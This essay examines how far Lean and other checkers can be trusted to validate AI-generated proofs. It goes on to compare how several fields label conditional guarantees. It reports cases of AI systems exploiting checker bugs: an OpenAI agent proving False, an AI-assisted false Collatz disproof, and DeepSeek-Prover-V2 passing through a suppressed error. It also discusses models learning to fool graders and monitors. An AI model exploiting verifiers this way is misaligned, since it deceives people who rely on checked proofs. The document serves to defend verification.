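Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (21 August 2026) describes a subtler bug that Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Once the kernel had established that a equals b and that b equals c, it stored all three as equal. But its equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal things. A direct check of whether a equals c might therefore have failed, which meant the result depended on earlier checks. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to write two proofs of False. They made the kernel generate a rule for computing with a new type that contradicted the rule's own description. nanoda rejected both proofs.

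*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a Lean developer's account of that summer, gives two reasons for the sudden concern. First, AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and after years with very few, a short burst of them came to light in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Second, AI agents were writing ever longer proofs, so people wondered whether an agent might look for a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner calls the second worry theoretical and has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to.

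### The false Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It was wrong, but both Lean and nanoda accepted it.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the error to nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A whole number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another whole number. In a nested definition, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a folder consists of a name and a list of folders. The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type that stands for "list of folders" and working with that.

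The bug involved types with a parameter that does not affect how their members are built, like a label on the list that nothing in the list refers to. The auxiliary type omits such a parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression the user supplied for it, and a malformed one could lead to a proof of False. Lean's elaborator would have caught the expression, but Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

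nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions extract a component from an object, such as the first half of a pair, and nanoda did not verify that the object was of the type that the expression named. Kumar's file put an expression with this very fault in the place where the official kernel didn't look. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the developers had fixed it about a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

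Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the Lean developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug worked even against Comparator, and advised anyone who handles malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same flaw to prove 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, so nothing in its output distinguished the proof from a valid one. Brossard pointed out that any company that had used Lean proofs as evidence in a safety or security certification could not rely on them until it had rechecked them with the repaired kernel. The advisory also quotes de Moura's comment that this "is going to keep happening."

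Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, because the attack needed one. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. A kernel that is safe only if another program filters out bad terms loses the advantage of being small.

### What a second checker adds

De Moura still recommends independent checkers, because the false disproof needed two bugs in two programs. How much a second checker helps depends on where the false proofs come from.

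Suppose one honest but mistaken proof in a million happens to trigger a bug in one checker, and likewise for a second. If these accidents are independent, only one in a trillion gets past both. But someone who wants a false proof accepted will look for a bug in each checker and a way to use both in the same file, which may be only two or three times as much work as finding one bug. The same is true of an AI agent that tries variations until the checkers accept one.

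Checkers can also share a mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. nanoda is not a port, but it accepted another false proof, which the developers dealt with in August. When the official kernel checked whether an expression was a proposition and could not determine the expression's type, it treated the expression as not being one instead of reporting an error, which disabled a safeguard. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug.

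The developers have since encouraged people to write more checkers, and Breitner counts 36 in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. A large and varied collection makes it harder to find an invalid proof that they all accept, but such a proof remains possible however many checkers there are.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Carneiro names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three ways to prevent kernel mistakes. Tests are least useful for rare bugs, because these tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of. Formal verification means proving that the kernel accepts only correct proofs.

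Carneiro's lean4lean project has been working on such a proof for years. The work exposed an error in an earlier paper proof about Lean's logic, so some properties that had seemed proved became conjectures again, including that an expression has essentially only one type. The correctness of the checker depended on these properties, but Lean's consistency could be proved without them. In a later version of the paper, Carneiro reports that the work also exposed a soundness bug. When the Collatz bug appeared in July 2026, the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks completing this part would have revealed the bug.

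Looking for a quicker way, Breitner first tried a checker, begun on 30 July, that justified each of its steps in a simpler logic, much as a solver does when it writes a certificate. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. A checker with a proof that covers all its runs doesn't need to justify each one separately. The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

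The consistency proof gives everything con-leche accepts a meaning in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. The set for False is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out both programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic.

The guarantee is still conditional. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something more, in this case that the set theory is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. A bug in the compiler or runtime that turns con-leche into a running program is a more practical concern. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Someone who runs both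 is protected unless the Lean and Rust tools fail on the same proof.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so its guarantee looks circular. If that kernel had another bug and the proof happened to rely on it, the guarantee would be worthless. This seems unlikely, and anyone can recheck the proof with other kernels, but the possibility is a reason to keep checkers that don't depend on Lean at all.

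On Mathlib, the verified kernel con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Since October 2026, Lean users have been able to run `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. De Moura warns that the current method doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

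### Failures that leave the kernel alone

A correct kernel would not have prevented some of the best-known failures. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a tiny file that Lean's editor marked as a correct proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The firm found the flaw that allowed this while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

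The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text by its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and takes the result as proved. A Lean file used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it was not, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, since anyone who uses this command agrees to trust the compiler. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, which readers can see by listing the theorem's axioms but not by looking at the editor's check marks.

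The two bugs that kirancodes.me reported in the compression program lean-zip were outside what its developers had proved, and one of them was in Lean's runtime. Runtime bugs can also affect mathematical proofs, because the official kernel uses the same runtime, so even a small kernel can depend on a large body of trusted code. One of the August fixes was for a counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object. An attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make this 32-bit counter overflow, so that the runtime would reuse memory the kernel still needed, and could then use this to prove False. Lean's developers also replaced an old version of an outside library for large-number arithmetic, because its bugs could make the kernel calculate wrongly in rare cases.

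The third kind of failure involves an AI system that learns to exploit the software that grades it. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, May 2025) traced three wrong solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, to a missing error message in an old version of Lean. The command `apply?`, which suggests proof steps, left a hole in the proof without reporting it. When a real error followed, Lean suppressed the message because it involved the hole, which Lean treated as already reported. Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results, but it displayed no error. The build succeeded, and so did a separate recheck by the kernel, because the theorem was not there for it to check.

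A Lean developer, Kim Morrison, classed this as a user-interface bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. The bug probably affected the model's published results only slightly. Rute (2025) expected the model's score on one standard benchmark to change by less than a percentage point, but found it suspicious that the trick was common in the output of a smaller version of the model. Zhu thought the model had come across the bug by generating a huge number of attempts.

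This doesn't quite contradict Breitner, who was writing about agents that set out to exploit a bug, but a model can exploit one without intending to. If training rewards whatever the grader accepts, it reinforces tricks that fool the grader along with real proofs. The remedy in this case was a simple check by a grading program written for students, which looked for the theorem by name and reported that it was missing.

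### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A Lean file can also contain a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
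4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements are much longer. In October, Axiom Math proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Of the 290 or so papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

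The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because its formal statement, only a few lines long, was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. When Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, readers only had to check that those lines and the definitions behind them matched the mathematics, without reading the other 17 million lines.

Compiling the code mainly required computing power. (When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes.) Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from the next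 day, adds that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

The third question matters because a project can change what a familiar name means. Its final line might read "the Riemann hypothesis" while a definition elsewhere makes the statement trivial. Comparator guards against this with two files. The challenge file states the theorem without its proof and imports only trusted libraries. The solution file is the untrusted project. Comparator checks that the theorem in the solution, including every definition its statement uses, matches the one in the challenge. For the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche made the same comparison independently, and the two tools agreed. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

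To answer the fourth question, the checkers worked from an inert export, a file that lists definitions and proof terms as plain data. It contains no metaprograms, so it can't run anything on the machine that reads it. This blocks attacks that interfere with the kernel from within the same process, like the one Hulin's bug allowed. A kernel can still wrongly accept a malformed term, which is how Kumar's file got past Comparator.

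The export was 62 gigabytes. nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche in a little over three minutes on 64. lean4lean, which checked the compiled files rather than the export, accepted all 175,187 declarations, although five initially exceeded its default step limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they did not support one of the types in the proof. By the time of the joint statement, the official kernel, newer versions of both verified checkers and several checkers in other programming languages had accepted the export. Rubinstein separately compiled the project, rechecked it with the official kernel and nanoda, and found no errors.

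This proof could be wrong only if it triggered faults in many different programs at once, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false theorem. The communities stated "full confidence" in the proof, which seems justified. These checks are much stronger evidence than "checked in Lean" usually means.

The checks apply only to the Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper about a different result, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs did not correspond, so the Lean check did not verify the written one. Alpöge had released no written proof, so this problem could not arise.

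### A bet on expert review

After the Collatz episode, two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof could get past both software and human reviewers. One side wins if someone publishes such a proof within a year, it passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count.

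The bettor who expects this to happen has worked in both cybersecurity and formal methods. He argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Such training would reward a model for defeating both the kernel and any monitors, and a model that can do that could probably deceive many people too. He also thinks people learn humility from working in security, because attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

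The other bettor writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. He agrees that there will be more bugs and that models will try to exploit them, but he doubts that the result would survive two days of expert scrutiny. Tampering with how Lean processes a file requires distinctive commands that a text search can find. An exploit also has to look normal however experts inspect it. For example, if someone writes out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Because the export is inert, experts can also examine a suspicious proof with any tool without running the attacker's code.

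The Collatz file would not have settled the bet. Three days passed between its publication and the bug report, but even the bettor who expects a false proof to survive says anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could spot the cheating. A file of 17 million lines would have far more places to hide the same trick.

The verified checkers have improved the sceptic's odds against kernel bugs, but they don't catch wrong statements, which he admits his analysis barely covers. A false proof that lasts 48 hours therefore seems more likely to come from a definition that nobody read closely than from a kernel. Proofs about software are especially prone to this because their statements are usually long. To state in Lean that the gate is safe, engineers would have to define a command, a valid signature, the network and the distance from a catalogued attack. If one of those definitions were wrong,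 every kernel could correctly accept the proof even if the gate were unsafe.

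## How different communities grade conditional guarantees

People who reuse a proof or a computed result rarely repeat the checks behind it. They rely on a label, such as the words "assuming GRH" in a theorem, a solver's rank in a competition or a tool's qualification for aviation software. Some labels give the exact condition, but others reduce it to a score or a class, so later users can't tell what the guarantee depends on.

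### Number theory and computer algebra

Mathematicians state the conjecture in the theorem itself, often with opening words such as "Assume GRH". Anyone who uses the conclusion in another proof has to repeat the assumption, though only referees and careful readers enforce this.

The assumption is easier to overlook in software. The warning that PARI/GP's class groups depend on GRH appears in the manual but not in the output. In one of the manual's examples, the program prints a class group as [3], which looks the same whether or not the result has been certified. Many other commands take this result as input, so their answers may depend on GRH too.

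The program's certification command returns 1 if the result is correct. Otherwise it may report an error or run forever. Each result needs to be certified only once. A version that takes less computation proves only that the true class group is a quotient of the computed one, meaning the same group or a smaller one. If GRH is false, the program could end its list of primes too early and compute a group that is too small. This version rules out that error, but the computed group could still be too large if the program missed a relation.

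By default, the factors that PARI/GP reports for a whole number have passed a primality test but have not been proven prime. Users can turn on a separate setting that makes the program prove each factor prime.

SageMath, a mathematics system that uses PARI/GP for number fields, has the opposite default. SageMath's *Global proof preferences* describes a "proof" setting for each area of the software, which is on unless the user turns it off. While it is on, SageMath should return only results that don't depend on an unproven conjecture or an algorithm with some chance of error. This can be slow. According to the documentation, testing whether 10^1000 + 453 is prime with the setting on would hang "forever".

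The off position allows both randomized tests and methods that rely on an unproven conjecture. The documentation describes the faster methods as having "a very small probability of being wrong". That description fits a randomized test such as Miller–Rabin, which has a proven error bound, but not a method that relies on a conjecture, because there is no such bound on the chance that the conjecture is false. Repeating a randomized test also reduces the risk of error, whereas repeating a calculation that assumes GRH does not make GRH more likely.

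LMFDB, an online database of number fields and related objects, marks the individual entries whose calculation used GRH, so readers see the condition next to the result. But "GRH" covers several hypotheses, and the proofs of November 2026 settled only some of them. For example, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* also covers the zeta function of every field formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number. The class-group bounds for those fields need the hypothesis for further L-functions, however, so their marks generally have to stay. Anyone updating the database has to work out which hypothesis each field's mark stands for.

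### Proof assistants

Lean can produce a list of conditions automatically. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, accepts three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from anything known to be non-empty.
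- `Quot.sound`: users may treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

If a user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`. Suppose an engineer uses `sorry` for one case of a lemma about how the gate reads commands. A colleague uses the lemma to prove a theorem about signatures, and a third person uses that theorem to prove that the gate is safe. To list the axioms behind the safety theorem, Lean checks everything its proof mentions, then everything those items mention, and so on, which leads it to the lemma. The list therefore includes `sorryAx`, even if the third person has never heard of the lemma.

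The list includes only the axioms that the proof uses. When Sutherland checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean environment contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's own core, but the five main theorems used only the standard three.

A Lean user can record a conjecture in two ways. Declaring it as an axiom puts it on the axiom list of every theorem that relies on it. Writing it into a theorem as a hypothesis keeps it off that list but makes it part of the statement, so a later proof can use the conclusion only by proving the hypothesis or assuming it again. Both methods carry the condition into later theorems, whereas on paper each author has to remember to repeat "assuming GRH".

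They also make it easy to remove a condition once someone has proved it. The user replaces the axiom with the proved theorem and recompiles, and the axiom disappears from every list. This became much more practical for GRH on 25 November. According to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original had 17 million lines, too many for most projects to import.

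Other proof assistants keep similar records. Rocq's command `Print Assumptions` lists axioms, unfinished proofs, and places where the user switched off one of the kernel's checks. In Isabelle, an oracle is a program or shortcut whose results the kernel accepts without proof. Isabelle records which oracles each theorem depends on, including `sorry`.

ACL2, which engineers have used mainly to verify hardware and software, requires a trust tag before a file can use a feature that might make the prover unsound, such as custom code that bypasses normal checks. The tag applies to the whole file and to any file that includes it, so a theorem can carry a tag that its own proof didn't need. Tagging whole files is more cautious than Lean's list but less informative, and people may ignore the tags if too many files have them.

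All these records cover only logical conditions. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, distinguishes trusting a proof about a program from trusting the running program. In the guide's account, trusting the running program also requires that hand-written replacements for Lean functions match the functions' definitions and that two compilers preserve the program's meaning. These extra conditions don't appear in the axiom list of a theorem about the program. The list can't reveal a kernel bug either; for example, it was empty for Brossard's false proof of 0 = 1.

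### Cryptography

Cryptographers grade assumptions by how much reason there is to believe them and how easily they could be shown false. They rank unconditional security highest, since it needs no assumption about what attackers can compute. The one-time pad achieves this by combining a message with a random key of the same length. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, so the method is rarely practical.

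Standard hardness assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, come next. "Standard" is an informal label meaning roughly that many people have studied the problem for a long time, so it depends on reputation and can be slow to reflect new developments.

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed a more exact criterion. Roughly, an assumption is falsifiable if someone could disprove it by winning a challenge that an efficient referee sets and marks. The assumption that factoring is hard qualifies, because the referee can multiply two random primes, hand over the product and check the answer by multiplying. A "knowledge assumption" usually doesn't qualify. One example is the claim that anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent that connects them. A referee can inspect the pair but can't tell whether the person who produced it knows the exponent.

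An assumption can be falsifiable without being likely to be true. Castryck and Decru falsified SIKE's assumption, and because it was falsifiable, everyone could see at once that it had failed.

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai argued in 2016 that falsifiability was too weak a requirement for cryptographic assumptions. The assumption "this signature scheme is secure" is falsifiable, since a referee can check a forgery, but a proof of security that starts from it is circular. They wanted cryptographers to rely on assumptions that can be stated without reference to the scheme being proved secure, so that other people have a reason to study them.

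Idealised models are a different kind of condition. In the random oracle model, a proof treats a hash function as if it returned a fresh random value for every new input. Real hash functions don't do this, because they are fixed programs that anyone can read. Assuming that computers calculate with exact real numbers is a similar idealisation, but error bounds can account for the difference there, and the random oracle model has no such bound. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. The schemes were artificial, and most cryptographers still accept proofs in the model as useful evidence.

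Designers sometimes have little choice about what their guarantees assume. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved in 2011 that the usual kind of security proof can't establish the security of succinct non-interactive proofs for all of NP from any falsifiable assumption. The security analyses of Ethereum's proof systems rely on the random oracle model, so their "provable" bits of security are still conditional, even though they don't depend on the proximity-gap conjectures.

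A scheme's security guarantee can also be weaker than the grade of its assumption suggests. A security proof shows how to turn a successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem, and this conversion may be inefficient. If solving the problem takes 2^128 steps and the conversion multiplies the attacker's work by 2^20 (about a million), the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^108 steps. Tools such as soundcalc can do this calculation for particular systems, but designers generally have to collect the assumptions and losses of each component by hand.

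### Solver and verifier competitions

Competitions grade tools instead of individual answers. The SAT Competition has the strictest rule about evidence. In its main track, "unsatisfiable" counts as a solution only if the solver also writes a certificate that an approved checker accepts. A solver that gives a wrong answer faces disqualification. Each certificate applies to only one formula, so a solver's good result in the competition is weak evidence that its answer to another formula is correct if the user kept no certificate.

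SV-COMP, a competition for tools that verify programs, relies more on penalties. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that this year's edition used 36,402 problems about C programs and 1,731 about Java programs. The scores for each answer are:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof that the program has the property | +2 |
| Wrong proof | −32 |
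| Correct report of a violation | +1 |
| False alarm | −16 |

A wrong proof loses twice as many points as a false alarm, which fits the greater danger of a false assurance. But the penalty is small by the standards of safety engineering. If a verifier is right with probability p, claiming a proof earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same. A developer who wanted only to win could let the tool guess whenever its answer was 95% likely to be right.

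The penalty also depends on how the organisers group the problems. They divide each category's score by its number of problems, then average the categories. If a group contains one category of 100 problems and another of 900, a wrong proof takes 160 points off the group's total in the small category and about 18 in the large one. This prevents large categories from dominating the result, but the penalty does not depend on how much harm the error could do.

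In SV-COMP, a verifier that claims a program is correct often also has to supply a witness, a record that helps a separate program, called a validator, confirm the claim. If no validator confirms a required witness, the verifier gets no points, even if its answer is right. In 2026 Beyer and Strejček cut the validators' time limit for these witnesses from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem, which is about what people require of a solver's certificate.

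The requirement has large gaps. Correctness witnesses were not available for memory safety, or in the main categories for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complex memory structures. In those categories, a claim of correctness was enough without a witness. SV-COMP plans to make validation mandatory in 2027 for termination and for some properties of multi-threaded programs.

In the separate contest for validators, the organisers often don't know whether a witness is correct, so they use a vote. If at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree, the majority's verdict becomes the expected result. Developers can challenge it, but until they do, validators that share a mistake can outvote one that is right.

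VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, has a similar scale. In recent editions, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The penalty does little to discourage errors that nobody can detect. Under this scoring, SobolBox's 204 unsound claims in 2026 would have earned 1,720 points before any rescaling, even if both of its recorded errors were among them.

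The Termination Competition, which compares tools that prove programs eventually stop, has separate categories for certified proofs. In these categories, a tool must write its proof in a standard format, and a checker verified in Isabelle must accept it. Tools can still compete without certificates in the ordinary categories. Users can therefore see how many problems a tool solves with checked proofs and how many more it reports solving without them.

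### Verified software

Developers of verified software sometimes publish their assumptions as a list. Besides the assumptions about assembly code, start-up code, hardware and devices described earlier, the seL4 list includes the assumption that the code managing the processor's caches and address translation is correct and doesn't affect the microkernel in other ways. For virtual memory, the developers proved the conditions they think make memory behave as their model expects. The proof assistant didn't require them to include every necessary condition, so users have to trust that the developers found them all.

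Some assumptions apply to only one theorem. seL4's proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so they limit the conclusion to the channels it includes. If an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, the theorem still holds. The proof that the code behaves as specified doesn't need this assumption, so giving the claim "seL4 is verified" a single label would hide the difference between the two proofs.

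seL4's list of assumptions has become shorter over time. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processor types, the developers can now prove that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins the compiled parts. This proof depends partly on two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers acknowledge offer less assurance than a proof assistant. It therefore replaces a broad assumption about the compiler with a narrower one, that the solvers answered particular queries correctly.

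A list tells users what to check, but someone still has to check it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several servers cooperate: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Typical consequence |
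|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | Servers crashed, lost data or gave wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let faulty programs pass; one stopped the prover from running |

Chapar's guarantee depended on a clearly stated condition that its implementation didn't meet. Its algorithms assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. When researchers reported this, the developers correctly replied that the guarantee held if the stated communication properties held.

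Other conditions were implicit. Verdi's shim layer assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in two parts could crash the server. When Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, it truncated the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. The proof also didn't cover memory use. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could run out of stack memory and crash while listing the missing entries, even though the code that crashed had been generated from the verified program.

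The bugs in IronFleet's tools were worse for anyone who relied on the word "verified". The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup, before any of its logic ran. The build tool stopped reading the output after an earlier message that reported no errors, so it did not detect the crash and accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

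The researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about one specification bug. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that prevents the server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers knew that the specification didn't cover this and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to make the limit clear. A user who expected protection against repeated requests would have been wrong about what the proof guaranteed, although nobody had made a false claim.

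Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. Users and developers had reported 12 bugs within a year in comparable parts of four unverified systems. The researchers caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs were effective for the parts of the systems they covered.

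The errors were concentrated in a small part of the trusted base, usually a few hundred lines where verified and unverified components met. The study focused on the systems' own source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in operating systems or compilers. It covered only three prototypes, so the exact proportions mean little. The researchers' tests of the boundaries between verified and unverified components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests that checking the assumptions would have taken fairly little work compared with writing the proofs.

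### Safety regulators

Regulators ask a company to justify its tools and assumptions before it relies on them. In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C assigns levels from A to E according to how serious a failure would be, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests, but the company has to justify the soundness of each method and describe and justify all assumptions behind the analysis. Examples in DO-333 include assumptions about the target computer, which rounding can violate, and about the range of the data, which Ariane 5 violated.

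DO-330 covers tool qualification, which is necessary when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The effort depends on what the tool could do wrong. For Level A software, a code generator that could insert an error needs the strictest of five qualification levels. A verifier that could miss an error needs the fourth level if its results also justify skipping other work, and the fifth otherwise. If a solver produces a certificate for every answer and a separate checker confirms it, the company could argue that it needs to qualify only the checker. Certificates therefore have commercial value, because a small checker should be much easier to qualify than a solver like Z3.

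ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, assigns a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. The level depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one and, if so, how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. Level 1 requires no qualification. The same solver could therefore be at level 1 in a project that checks all its certificates and at level 3 in one that trusts its answers without checking them.

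IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, puts more weight on the tool's role. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce output that doesn't contribute to the executable program. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. A solver would normally be in T2.

These classes determine how much evidence a company must provide for a tool, and don't measure the tool's reliability. A solver with 400 known soundness bugs and one with none would be in the same class if engineers used them for the same purpose. Any difference in reliability would have to appear in the evidence for each tool. This evidence applies to a particular version and use, so the company has to reassess the tool when either changes.

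### The schemes compared

| Community | Names the condition? | Label spreads by itself? | Who pays for a wrong claim? | When the condition's status changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory and computer algebra | Yes, though "GRH" can be ambiguous | No | People who built on the result | A proof makes the theorems unconditional at once, but people update manuals and databases by hand |
| Cryptography | Usually | No | Mainly the system's users | Designers lengthen keys or replace the scheme |
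| Proof assistants | Yes, for logical conditions | Yes | People who relied on the proof | The user replaces the axiom and recompiles |
| Competitions | No, they score answers | No | The tool's developers, in points or rank | Organisers may change the rules for later editions |
| Verified software such as seL4 | Yes, in a published list | No | The system's users | Developers revise the list |
| Safety regulators | Yes, in the project's documents | No | The company pays for evidence in advance; the public bears the harm | The company reassesses the tool or analysis |

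Only proof assistants automatically mark later results as conditional, and only for conditions that someone has stated in their logic. If Chapar's proof had included the hypothesis "the network delivers each packet exactly once", Lean or Rocq would have tracked it through every later theorem that relied on it. Neither tool could have detected that the program used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. DO-333 would require someone to justify the assumption, but the justification is in a separate document, which an engineer can leave behind when copying the software into another project.

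The schemes also differ in who has a reason to find errors. A competitor in SV-COMP gains if a rival's wrong proof is exposed, and anyone can rerun the tools on the public problems. A company that has spent a large sum qualifying a tool has less reason to look for bugs that would force it to start again. Its customers, who would suffer from an error, often can't inspect the evidence.

None of these schemes gives the probability that a named condition is false. Miller–Rabin's error bound covers bad luck in choosing the bases but not a bug in the program. Cryptographers calculate an attacker's chance of success by assuming that the underlying problem is hard. The 94% in SV-COMP is the point at which a guess becomes worthwhile, and does not measure how often verifiers are right.

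IEC 61508 sets numerical targets. At its highest integrity level, a safety function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate the contribution of random hardware faults and compare it with the target. For software, the standard prescribes development and verification methods instead of a calculated failure rate. DO-178C likewise states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The sum of the hardware failure rates therefore doesn't account for the solver, the compiler or any unproven conjecture the design depends on.

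## How much an unmet condition adds to the risk

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the argument behind it is sound, and among a billion arguments that looked equally careful, many would probably have hidden flaws. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used a standard rule of probability to work out what follows. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

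P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X if A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, which is about 1,000 times the report's own figure and accounts for nearly all the risk.

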